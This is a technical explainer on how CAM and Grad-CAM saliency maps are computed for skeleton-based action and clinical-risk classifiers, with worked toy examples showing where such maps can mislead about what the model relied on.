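# CAM and Grad-CAM as saliency methods for pose-sequence classifiers: how they work and where they mislead

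## Pose-sequence classifiers and the question a saliency map answers

Class activation mapping (CAM) and gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) are methods for explaining a single output of a neural network. Each produces a saliency map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to that output. Researchers first made these maps for photographs, with the scores shown as colour over the picture. A pose sequence records where a person's joints are from frame to frame, so its scores are shown as colour on the joints of a stick figure. A pose-sequence classifier takes this record and predicts an action, a gesture or a clinical risk, such as an infant's risk of cerebral palsy. The classifier outputs only the prediction, and researchers use the saliency map to try to explain it.

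### Joints, frames and coordinates

A pose sequence is an array of numbers with three axes: frames, joints and coordinates. (Clips with two people need a fourth.) The numbers come from either a pose estimator, which is a program that finds joints in ordinary video, or a depth sensor such as Microsoft's Kinect, which measures the distance to points in a scene and so gives positions in three dimensions. Yan, Xiong and Lin (2018) used both in *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*. Their pose estimator, OpenPose, gave 18 joints, each with a horizontal position, a vertical position and a confidence value. Their Kinect data had 25 joints with three spatial coordinates each, so a 300-frame clip is an array of 300 × 25 × 3 = 22,500 numbers. The array leaves out the rest of the scene, including anything the person was holding.

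Engineers usually rework these numbers before the network receives them. Song, Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Action Recognition with Incomplete Skeletons*, gave each joint nine numbers per frame for its position, its change of position between frames, and its position relative to the centre of the trunk. A saliency score for the wrist in such a model covers all nine. Song and Shan (2020), in *Stronger, Faster and More Explainable*, padded short clips with zeros to reach 300 frames, and a saliency map includes scores for those empty frames too. If the pose estimator loses a wrist for a few frames, the array contains a sudden jerk that never happened, and a saliency map may well highlight it even if it represents the model correctly.

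Two datasets recur in the experiments on CAM and Grad-CAM. NTU RGB+D 60 holds 56,880 Kinect clips of 40 people performing 60 actions in a laboratory, filmed by three cameras at once. The last ten actions involve two people. The dataset's cross-subject test uses people absent from training, and its cross-view test uses a camera absent from training. The other dataset consists of 557 videos of infants, which researchers have used to train networks that predict cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement and posture. Saliency maps are easier to judge on NTU RGB+D 60, because anyone can say which arm should matter in a clip of drinking, while few people can tell which of an infant's joints predicts a diagnosis.

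### From a raised wrist to a class score

Suppose someone lifts a cup with the right hand and drinks. The table shows invented heights for the right wrist over seven frames.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist height (metres) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Filter output | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |

The bottom row is the result of a convolution, which *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) describes as sliding a filter over the series. The filter here is the short list (−1, 0, 1). At each frame it takes the height one frame later and subtracts the height one frame earlier, so its output is large while the wrist rises. The row of outputs is a feature map, and each position in it is a cell. A real network has hundreds of filters, and training sets their values. Further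 layers apply new filters to the feature maps of the layer before. Between layers, a function called a ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

The last part of the network, the head, turns the final feature maps into class scores. The simplest head starts with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its mean. The mean of the five cells above is 0.24. Suppose a second filter detects a hand near the face, and its feature map has a mean of 0.5. The head multiplies each mean by a class-specific weight and adds the results. With weights of 5 and 4, the score for drinking is 5 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.2. With weights of 10 and −1, the score for throwing is 10 × 0.24 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.9. The softmax function then converts these raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If there are no other classes, these are 79% for drinking and 21% for throwing.

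A gradient is the rate at which one number changes as another changes. If any one cell of the first feature map rises by 0.1, the mean rises by 0.02 and the drinking logit rises by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The gradient of that logit with respect to that cell is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. Software computes the gradients for every cell at once by working backwards from the logit. CAM builds its map from the feature maps and the head's weights, while Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients in place of the weights.

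Real classifiers differ in what one filter covers, which determines what a saliency map can show. The simplest kind uses one-dimensional convolution over time. Yan and colleagues tested one as a baseline. It joins all the coordinates of a frame into one list (75 numbers for a Kinect skeleton) and slides its filters along the frames only. From the first layer on, each filter combines all the joints, so the feature maps have a time axis but no joint axis. A CAM map of the drinking clip could mark when the cup goes up, but not the arm that lifts it.

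A second kind of classifier lays the array out as an image. Each row is a joint, each column is a frame, and the three coordinates take the place of red, green and blue. An ordinary image network then slides small square filters over it. Its feature maps do have a joint axis, but people choose the order of the rows. If the rows list the left arm and then the right, each from shoulder to hand, a filter centred on the left hand also covers the right shoulder, so high scores in that region could belong to either joint. Song and colleagues make the related criticism that these networks have difficulty using the spatial structure of the skeleton.

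The spatio-temporal graph convolutional network, or ST-GCN, which Yan and colleagues introduced, takes its neighbourhoods from the body. Its graph has one node for each joint in each frame. Edges link joints that the skeleton connects, and also link each joint to itself in the next frame. A graph convolution then updates every joint from its neighbours:

new value at joint i = Σ over j of (1 / Z_ij) · W_g(j) · (old value at joint j)

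Here j runs over joint i and the joints one link away. W_g(j) is a set of learned weights for the group g that j belongs to, and Z_ij, the number of neighbours in that group, stops a large group from dominating. The best version has three groups: the joint itself, neighbours nearer the centre of the body, and neighbours farther out. For the right wrist, these are the wrist, the elbow and the hand. Separate weights let a filter compute differences, such as how far the hand has moved relative to the wrist. On Kinetics (a large set of YouTube clips with 400 classes), Yan and colleagues got 29.9% accuracy with three groups, but 19.3% when they put all the neighbours into one group, which amounts to averaging them.

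After each graph convolution, a second convolution runs over nine frames of each joint separately. The full network stacks nine such layers, two of which halve the number of time positions, so 300 frames become 75 positions. The last layer has 256 filters. For a Kinect skeleton, each filter produces a feature map F_k(t,v) with 75 × 25 = 1,875 cells, one for each time position t and joint v. Global average pooling reduces these maps to 256 numbers for the head. On the cross-subject test of NTU RGB+D 60, the network reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for a network that convolves only over time.

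Graph networks are well suited to saliency maps that colour a skeleton, because every cell keeps the label of a joint. But values travel one link per layer, so after nine layers the cell for the right wrist can contain information from joints up to nine links away as well as the wrist itself.

### Three questions about one coloured skeleton

A saliency map might show a stick figure with a bright red right arm under the word "drinking". The image seems to show what the model used, what would change the model's output, and what matters in the act of drinking. These are separate questions, and their answers differ even for the toy filter above.

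The model's score for drinking came partly from the rising wrist, and a map of where the score arose peaks at frame 4, which has the largest cell. Moving the wrist 5 centimetres higher in frame 4 alone adds 0.05 to the cell at frame 3 and subtracts 0.05 from the cell at frame 5, so the mean stays at 0.24. Moving it in frame 3 or frame 5 produces the same cancellation. With this filter, small changes to the wrist affect the logit only in the first two and last two frames, where the map is dimmest. The map and the test of moving the wrist are both correct, but they measure different things, so the peak at frame 4 doesn't mean that changing the wrist there would change the prediction.

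The real movement is drinking because liquid goes from a cup into a mouth, but the array contains neither cup nor liquid. Such omissions are common. On Kinetics, Yan and colleagues report 30.7% for their skeleton model and 57.0% for a model that uses the video frames, and they attribute the gap to classes that depend on objects and scenes. On 30 classes that depend strongly on body motion, the skeleton model scored 72.4% and a frame-based model 70.4%. Song and Shan found that their model classified less than 70% of clips correctly for both reading and writing, and they point out that the data record only two joints for each hand. A map for "reading" will still colour some joints, although much of what separates reading from writing is missing from the array.

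The gap between the second and third questions also appears across a whole dataset. Song and colleagues trained an ST-GCN on complete skeletons, then tested it with the coordinates of chosen body parts set to zero. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.4% without the legs, to 60.5% without the right arm and to 50.2% without the trunk. Few people would name the trunk as the body part that best distinguishes most everyday actions. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, since a skeleton with its trunk coordinates at zero is unlike anything in the training clips.

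Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the model relied on, and plausibility is how well it matches what a person expects to matter. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) defines faithfulness as the ability to explain accurately the function the model has learned. A map can have either quality without the other, and an implausible map is sometimes more valuable. Selvaraju and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which are implausible signs of a profession. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A method tuned to give plausible maps would have hidden the classifier's reliance on gender. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

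Plausibility can be checked by looking at the map, but checking faithfulness requires a reference, and there is no direct record of what the model relied on. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as the reference. They covered patches of an image, measured how far the class score fell, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the ranking in the map. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. In a separate test on questions about images, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.136 with maps of where people looked. Grad-CAM did better than CAM on the occlusion test, but 0.254 is weak agreement. Occlusion is also an imperfect reference, because it shows which parts of the input would change the output if covered, and the toy filter shows that these can be far from the parts that produced the score.

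### From photographs to skeletons

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) developed CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* to locate objects in photographs with a network trained on labels alone, with no boxes drawn around the objects. Their best entry missed the object in 37.1% of test images when allowed five guesses, close to the 34.2% of an older network trained with boxes. This is evidence that CAM's maps land on the object, but it doesn't show whether they match what the network relied on, since a network can recognise a boat by the water around it. CAM also requires a head made of global average pooling and one layer of weights, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild and retrain standard networks, in most cases losing one or two percentage points of accuracy.

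Grad-CAM removed the need to rebuild the network, because it uses gradients, which exist for any differentiable head. Selvaraju and colleagues could therefore explain VGG-16, a widely used image network, without modifying it. The original network had a top-1 error rate of 30.4%, compared with 33.4% for the version rebuilt for CAM.

*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) adapted CAM from images to time series by replacing the two image coordinates with a single position in time. Its network has three one-dimensional convolutions, which keep the series at its full length, followed by global average pooling. Each cell of the last feature map therefore lines up with one time step. Wang and colleagues judged the resulting maps by eye. In one dataset of artificial curves, the map for the first class was brightest at a sharp drop in the signal.

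To apply CAM to skeletons, Song and colleagues replaced the image coordinates with a frame number and a joint number. They used it mainly to make the classifier more robust rather than to explain it. A first ST-GCN learns the task, CAM marks the joints it used, and a second network trains on the same clips with those joints suppressed, so that it has to use other joints. A third network can be added in the same way. With 50 frames hidden, the three networks together scored 40.6%, against 24.0% for a single ST-GCN, and with the trunk hidden they scored 70.6% against 50.2%. With the right arm hidden, there was no gain (60.4% against 60.5%). The gains suggest that CAM picks out joints the first network relies on, but they do not prove it, because three networks are also larger than one and Song and colleagues did not test suppressing joints at random.

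A year later, Song and Shan used CAM to explain two versions of a graph network, one with an added block that weights whole body parts. In their maps for throwing and drinking, the highlighted joints were mostly in the left arm for the version with the block and across most of the upper body for the plain version. They concluded that the block makes a model more explainable, but they showed only that it makes the maps more plausible. The plain network was almost as accurate (90.0% against 90.9% on the cross-subject test), and if it did draw on the whole upper body, its diffuse map was faithful.

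Das and Ortega applied Grad-CAM to skeleton graphs in 2022 and evaluated the maps quantitatively. To test faithfulness, they hid joints and measured the effect on the model. They also measured contrastivity, or how much the maps for different classes differ, and found it better in the cross-person setting than in the cross-view setting.

Both methods are now routine in the wider field of activity recognition, which also covers wearable and household sensors. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* (Kundu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of that field, describes attribution maps as the most prevalent form of explanation and Grad-CAM as widely adopted, but gives no counts. It also reports that researchers still commonly judge explanations by eye, and that studies measuring faithfulness or stability do so in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare.

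## Computing CAM: from pooled feature maps to scores for joints and frames

CAM combines a trained classifier's last feature maps with the weights of its head. The head averages each feature map over joints and time, then applies the weights to get a logit. Applying the weights before averaging gives the same logit, but also produces a score for every joint at every time position.

### Rearranging the logit

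Suppose each feature map F_k(t,v) has N cells, the head's weight on map k for class c is w_k^c, and the head also adds a learned constant b^c, the bias. The logit is the bias plus the weighted sum of the maps' means:

s^c = b^c + Σ_k w_k^c · (1/N) Σ_t,v F_k(t,v)

The weight w_k^c is the same for every cell, so it can move inside the sum over cells:

s^c = b^c + (1/N) Σ_t,v ( Σ_k w_k^c F_k(t,v) )

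The inner sum is one number per cell. It is the CAM map for class c:

M^c(t,v) = Σ_k w_k^c F_k(t,v)

The logit therefore exactly equals the bias plus the mean of the map, and each cell contributes M^c(t,v)/N to it. ST-GCN produces a map of 1,875 cells for a Kinect skeleton, so a cell with a score of 37.5 adds 0.02 to the logit.

Zhou and colleagues sum over the cells, while this derivation takes the mean. This difference changes the scale of the map but not its pattern. They also set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy. If a classifier keeps its bias, the bias is a part of the logit that belongs to no joint or frame. Spreading it evenly over the cells would keep their ranking but could turn negative scores positive.

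For a time series with no joint axis, the map is M^c(t) = Σ_k w_k^c F_k(t). The drinking example used two filters, one for a rising wrist and one for a hand near the face, with weights of 5 and 4 for the drinking class. The table adds invented values for the second filter.

| Frame | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_1, rising wrist | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
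| F_2, hand near face | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Map for drinking, 5F_1 + 4F_2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The mean of the map is 3.2, which is the logit for drinking. The rising-wrist filter peaks at frame 4, but the map peaks at frame 5, where the hand is near the face and the wrist is still moving up.

For skeleton graphs, Song and colleagues introduced the indexing by frame and joint that gives the form M^c(t,v) above. Averaging this map over time gives one score per joint, and averaging it over joints gives one score per time position. Both sets of scores have the same mean as the full map, so they account for the logit too. Some models, such as *Patch as Node* (2025), which combines skeletons with video, score two people separately and then combine the class scores. If the model averages those scores, each person has a separate map, and the final logit is the average of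 the two maps' means, plus the bias.

### Two frames and two joints

A smaller example has two frames, two joints (wrist and knee) and two filters. Class A has weights of 1 and −0.5 and a bias of zero.

| | Wrist, frame 1 | Knee, frame 1 | Wrist, frame 2 | Knee, frame 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| F_2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Map for A, F_1 − 0.5F_2 | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

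The head computes a logit of 1 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is also the mean of the map. The wrist's two cells add (4 + 2)/4 = 1.5 to the logit, and the knee's two cells subtract 0.5. A reader would conclude that the wrist supports class A and the knee counts against it.

The identity is a useful check on software. If the bias plus the mean of the map differs from the model's logit, the code has probably used the wrong layer or class. The check cannot detect mislabelled joints, because swapping the wrist and knee columns leaves the mean at 1. It also doesn't show that the information in a cell came from the joint named in its label, because the identity covers only what the head does with the last feature maps, and earlier layers have already mixed neighbouring joints and frames.

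### The same predictions with a different map

Suppose the classifier has a second class, B, with both weights 0 and no bias. Its logit is 0, so the softmax function gives class A a probability of e^1/(e^1 + e^0) ≈ 73%. If we add 1 to the second weight of both classes, A's weights become 1 and 0.5, and B's become 0 and 1.

| | Wrist, frame 1 | Knee, frame 1 | Wrist, frame 2 | Knee, frame 2 | Mean |
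|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for A, old weights | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Map for A, new weights | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Map for B, old weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map for B, new weights | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Both logits have risen by 2, so A's is still higher by 1 and its probability is still 73%. But the peak of A's map has moved from the wrist in frame 1 to the knee in frame 2, and the knee's scores have changed from negative to positive.

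The probabilities would match for any other clip as well. To see why, add an amount d_k to the weight of filter k in every class. Each logit changes by the same amount, a = Σ_k d_k · mean(F_k), whatever the class. Softmax then gives

e^(s^c + a) / Σ_j e^(s^j + a) = e^a · e^(s^c) / (e^a · Σ_j e^(s^j)) = e^(s^c) / Σ_j e^(s^j)

which is the original probability. The map, however, becomes

M^c(t,v) + Σ_k d_k F_k(t,v)

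and the added term generally differs from cell to cell. No amount of testing the classifier's probabilities could show which set of weights it has, so the probabilities cannot settle whether the wrist or the knee should be brighter. The exact accounting doesn't help either: the first map averages to a logit of 1, the second to a logit of 3, and both are correct.

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, give the same derivation for image classifiers. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check of the underlying symmetry, using 100 random changes to the weights of a ten-class head. Each change added a common vector to every class's weights and also mixed the features, with a compensating change in the weights. Over 1,000 inputs, no probability moved by more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The common vector changes a CAM map, but mixing the features does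 not, because the change in the weights compensates for it in every cell.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, argue more generally that single logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an image network. They added ten times the summed activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same, but its Grad-CAM maps moved to the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. Further training would not remove the added term, because the training error doesn't depend on it.

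That alteration needs an extra connection to one chosen cell. CAM's head applies the same weights to every cell, so changing those weights can only add a combination of the existing feature maps. This can't produce an arbitrary map, but it can still move the peak, as the two-joint example shows.

The ambiguity also affects the training design that uses CAM to choose which joints to suppress for the next network. *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Robust Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020), a later paper on that design, selects every joint that scores above a fixed threshold in the map for the true class. With a threshold of 3, the old weights in the example select only the wrist in frame 1, while the new weights also select the knee in frame 2. So two versions of the first network with identical predictions would give the second network different training data.

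### Mapping the difference between two classes

Subtracting one class's weights from another's removes whatever the two classes share. The difference map for A against B is

M^A(t,v) − M^B(t,v) = Σ_k (w_k^A − w_k^B) F_k(t,v)

An amount d_k added to both weights cancels in the difference map. In the example, both sets of weights give 4 and 2 for the wrist and −1 and −1 for the knee. Apart from the difference in biases, the mean of the map is s^A − s^B, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The map therefore accounts exactly for a quantity that the predictions determine. Here the mean is 1, and the natural logarithm of 73.1/26.9 is also 1.

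A positive score in a difference map means the cell contributes more to A's score than to B's. A difference map can reverse the impression an ordinary CAM map gives. In the drinking clip, the weights for throwing were 10 and −1, so the weights for drinking minus throwing are −5 and 5.

| Frame | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for drinking | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
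| Drinking minus throwing | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The rising wrist adds to the logit for drinking but adds twice as much to the logit for throwing. Frames 2 and 3 therefore lower the drinking logit relative to the throwing logit, even though their scores in the ordinary map are positive. The difference map peaks at frame 6, where the hand is near the face and has almost stopped rising.

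With 60 classes, each prediction has 59 possible comparisons, and they can have different peaks. The runner-up class is a natural choice when the question is why the classifier didn't choose it. Another option is to average the comparisons, weighting each rival in proportion to its probability. *Why Not Other Classes*, a paper on contrastive explanations, gets such an average by computing gradients from the softmax probability instead of the logit, and *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) endorses that result. The average is also unaffected by shared weights, but the gradients shrink towards zero as the classifier becomes certain, so the map needs rescaling before anyone compares it with another clip's.

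In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested comparisons between similar classes of birds, cars and other objects. They subtract γ times the similar class's logit from the target's, normally with γ = 0.6, and average over the three most similar classes. On a dataset of 525 bird species, they masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more confidence the target class lost than its closest rival. The difference was 0.192 with the comparison and 0.174 with plain Grad-CAM. The improvement was small but consistent across their three main datasets. Some of the ambiguity remains because subtracting 60% of a rival's weights removes only 60% of any shared amount, and removing all of it requires γ = 1.

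Oh and Noh propose a different remedy, a second head that gives each class its own yes-or-no output through a sigmoid function. A sigmoid converts each logit to a probability independently of the others, so raising all the logits does change the outputs. They freeze the rest of the network and train only this head. To test the maps, they multiply each image by its map and measure how far the class score falls. On bird photographs with ResNet-50 (another standard image network), the average fall for CAM improved from 44.2% to 13.9%. On car photographs with VGG-16, it worsened from 31.5% to 43.6%. The maps also explain the new head, while the old head still makes the predictions, and the two may rely on different features.

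A two-class model with a single sigmoid output, such as "high risk or not", needs neither remedy. Its logit is the log-odds between the two outcomes, so its ordinary CAM is already a difference map.

### How much weight decay helps

Training usually constrains, at least partly, the part of the weights that all classes share. Most classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability for the true class. For one clip, the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c) times the pooled features, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Both the p_c and the y_c sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore keeps the average of the classes' weights at its initial value, even as the weights of individual classes change. *When and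 how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) derives the same result for this loss.

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The loss does not counteract this shrinkage in the weights' average across classes, so that average decays towards zero. The penalty also selects one set of weights from all those that give the same probabilities. In the two-joint example, the squared weights total 1.25 for the old set and 2.25 for the new one. The minimum is 0.625, with A at 0.5 and −0.25 and B at −0.5 and 0.25, so that the two classes average to zero. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) proves that, with a squared penalty, the best weights for each feature average to zero across any number of classes. With two classes, A's map is then exactly half the difference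 map and peaks at the wrist.

Real training may stop well before that point. In *Stronger, Faster and More Explainable*, Song, Zhang, Shan and Wang trained their skeleton network for 70 epochs (passes through the data) with a weight decay of 0.0001, momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was twice divided by ten. They trained on 40,320 clips for the cross-subject test. If the learning rate rose linearly during their ten warm-up epochs, these settings would shrink the initial shared weights to about 1% of their size with 16 clips per step. With 64 clips per step, the weights would shrink only to about 32%, because larger batches mean fewer steps.

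The size of the shared part also depends on the number of classes. If the initial weights are independent random numbers, their average is typically about 13% of the size of a single weight over 60 classes and about 71% over two. A two-class softmax model, which is common in clinical work, therefore starts with a much larger shared part than a model of everyday actions. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, can also change the average during training, because the rescaled updates need not sum to zero.

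Rounding can make the average weight across classes grow. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, studied long training runs without weight decay. Once the correct logit exceeds all the others by about 16, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient for the correct class to exactly zero, while the gradients for the other classes survive. The gradients then no longer sum to zero, and the average weight can grow exponentially. In an image network trained on batches of 256, about half the samples had reached this state after a million steps. Most skeleton models are trained for far fewer steps, so this result is a reason to inspect the average weight, but it doesn't show that skeleton models usually have this problem.

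Even complete decay only imposes a convention, in which each class is compared with the average of all classes, so the classifier's behaviour alone doesn't determine a unique ordinary CAM map. In a model of 60 actions, a map for drinking would still highlight an arm movement that drinking shares with throwing if most other actions lack it.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why single-class explanations may look sensible despite the ambiguity. A classifier's logits can also act as a rough model of which inputs are typical of each class. In their experiments on small photographs, training that improved this implicit model also made the gradients more structured. If they are right, the part shared by all classes in an ordinary network reflects how typical the whole input is, rather than being arbitrary. That would explain why a single-class map looks tidy, but the map still wouldn't show why the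 classifier preferred one class to another.

### What negative scores mean

A negative score means that a cell lowers the class's logit. The last layer usually ends with a ReLU, so its feature maps contain no negative values, and negative scores come only from negative weights. Shifting a feature map's weight by the same amount for every class can change a score's sign without changing the class probabilities. In the two-joint example, subtracting 2 from the first weight of both classes changes A's weights to −1 and −0.5. Its scores are then −4 and −2 for the wrist, and −1 and −5 for the knee. Every cell now lowers A's logit, but A's probability is still 73%. Such a shift doesn't affect the signs in a difference map, where a negative score means that the cell favours the other class.

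Many programs set negative scores to zero before colouring the map. With the original weights, this leaves 4 and 2 for the wrist and 0 for the knee, with a mean of 1.5 instead of 1. The map no longer accounts exactly for the class score, and it no longer distinguishes a joint that counts against the class from one that plays no part. If every score is negative, the whole map is blank, as *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) describes for Grad-CAM. In a two-class difference map, the deleted values are all the evidence for the other class, which in a risk model would be every movement that counted towards a healthy prediction.

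Removing negative scores from the maps for A and B before subtracting can also change the result. For the knee, this gives 0 with the original weights, but −1 after adding 1 to the second weight of both classes. Subtracting first gives −1 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues likewise point out that subtracting two finished maps isn't equivalent to their method.

The usual argument for removing negative scores is that it helps locate objects. Selvaraju and colleagues found that keeping them raised Grad-CAM's localisation error by 15.3%, and they attribute negative values to confusion between several classes in one picture. Oh and Noh removed negative weights before adding up the feature maps. With their sigmoid head on ResNet-50, this raised the share of objects that CAM located correctly, given the right class, from 50.2% to 62.7%. The ordinary head scored 60.8%, so the sigmoid head did better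 on this measure only when negative weights were removed. These results support removing negative values when drawing a box around an object, but they do not show that evidence against a class is unimportant to the classifier.

Removing negative weights can create support where the full calculation gives none. In the two-joint example, the knee's full score in frame 2 is 2 − 3 = −1. Removing the negative weight reduces A's map to F_1, which raises that score to 2.

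Colour scales can also hide the sign and size of CAM scores. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues drew CAM maps for GunPoint, a dataset that tracks the horizontal position of a person's hand, with red for high contribution and blue for "almost no contribution". That scale has no colour for evidence against a class. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, criticise CAM more broadly for relying on calibration steps that are not part of training, which makes its values hard to interpret. For a pose sequence, a scale with white at zero and separate colours for positive and negative scores keeps the sign visible. Their size is lost when the software stretches every map to the same colours, unless the range of scores is printed beside the scale.

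### Which networks allow CAM, and what it costs

The derivation requires global average pooling followed by a single linear layer. It fails if a second layer with a ReLU is added, because the ReLU of an average differs from the average of the ReLUs. For the values 2 and −2, the first is 0 and the second is 1. The derivation also fails with max pooling, which keeps only the largest cell of each feature map, so the other cells don't contribute to the logit. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling in GoogLeNet, an image network. Classification errors were similar (35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling), but the localisation error, allowing five guesses, was lower with average pooling (43.0%) than with max pooling (45.3%).

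Rebuilding a network to suit CAM can reduce its accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the several dense layers in the head of AlexNet, an older image network, its classification error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, though adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. Skeleton networks seldom need this change. ST-GCN already has a suitable head, and *Patch as Node* still ends with average pooling, one linear layer and softmax.

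If the head is suitable, CAM needs no gradients and no extra run of the network, because the network already computes the feature maps when it makes a prediction. With ST-GCN's 256 filters and 1,875 cells, one map takes 256 × 1,875 = 480,000 multiplications, and maps for all 60 classes of NTU RGB+D 60 take 28.8 million. A difference map takes almost the same amount of computation as a single map, because the software can subtract one class's weights from the other's before applying the result to the feature maps.

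## Computing Grad-CAM, and when it gives the same map as CAM

Grad-CAM computes each filter's weight from gradients instead of taking it from the classifier's head, as CAM does. The two methods still give the same map on an ordinary ST-GCN, which has the head that CAM requires.

### The procedure

Selvaraju and colleagues defined the calculation for images. For a pose sequence, frames and joints replace the two image axes:

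1. Run the trained model forward on one clip. Store the feature maps F_k(t,v) of a chosen layer, usually the last one before the head, and read off the logit s^c.
2. Work backwards from the logit to the stored layer. This gives a gradient for every cell, g_k^c(t,v) = ∂s^c/∂F_k(t,v).
3. Average the gradients over the N cells of each feature map to get one weight per filter: α_k^c = (1/N) Σ_t,v g_k^c(t,v).
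4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results: L^c(t,v) = Σ_k α_k^c F_k(t,v).
5. Set negative scores to zero.

In pseudocode, for one person in a skeleton graph network:

```
put the model in evaluation mode        # no dropout
F, logits = model(clip)                 # F: filters x frames x joints
s = logits[c]                           # before softmax
G = gradient of s with respect to F     # same shape as F
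for each filter k:
    alpha[k] = mean of G[k] over frames and joints
L = sum over k of alpha[k] * F[k]       # keep this signed map
shown = max(L, 0)                       # frames x joints
```

The backward pass stops at the stored layer, so if that is the last layer before the head, it goes through only the head. The calculation doesn't use the skeleton graph's edges, because it averages over all the nodes. In *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, Patel and Sahni (2022) used the same formulas on graphs whose nodes were image patches. They credit Pope and colleagues (2019) with extending the methods to graph networks.

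In the drinking example, the head's weights are 5 for the rising-wrist filter and 4 for the hand-near-face filter, and each feature map has five cells. The gradient is 5/5 = 1 in every cell of the first map and 4/5 = 0.8 in every cell of the second, so the averages are also 1 and 0.8.

| Frame | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, 5F_1 + 4F_2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 16 |
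| Grad-CAM, F_1 + 0.8F_2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.2 |

Each Grad-CAM score is one fifth of the corresponding CAM score. The logit of 3.2 is the mean of the CAM scores and also the sum of the Grad-CAM scores.

### Why the maps match on a pooled head

The match holds for any clip if the head consists of global average pooling and one linear layer. The logit is then the bias plus the weighted sum of the maps' means, so each cell F_k(t,v) enters it once, multiplied by w_k^c/N. Its gradient is therefore

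g_k^c(t,v) = w_k^c / N

This value is the same for every cell of the map, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and α_k^c = w_k^c/N. Substituting this into step 4 gives

L^c(t,v) = (1/N) Σ_k w_k^c F_k(t,v) = M^c(t,v) / N

Before negative values are set to zero, the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map divided by N, the number of cells. Because N is positive, the division preserves the signs and ranking of the cells, and rescaling the colours removes the remaining difference. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) gives essentially this proof. Selvaraju and colleagues write in their main text that the two sets of weights are equal, but their appendix includes the constant.

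The constant matters when someone compares raw scores between clips. If a network accepts clips of different lengths, doubling the number of time positions halves the Grad-CAM score of a cell with the same activations but doesn't change its CAM score.

The two maps match because of algebra, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If a researcher computes both for an ST-GCN and finds a correlation of 1, the result shows that the code is consistent but adds no evidence about whether the classifier relied on the wrist. Any weakness in the CAM map, such as its dependence on weights that all classes share, is also in the Grad-CAM map.

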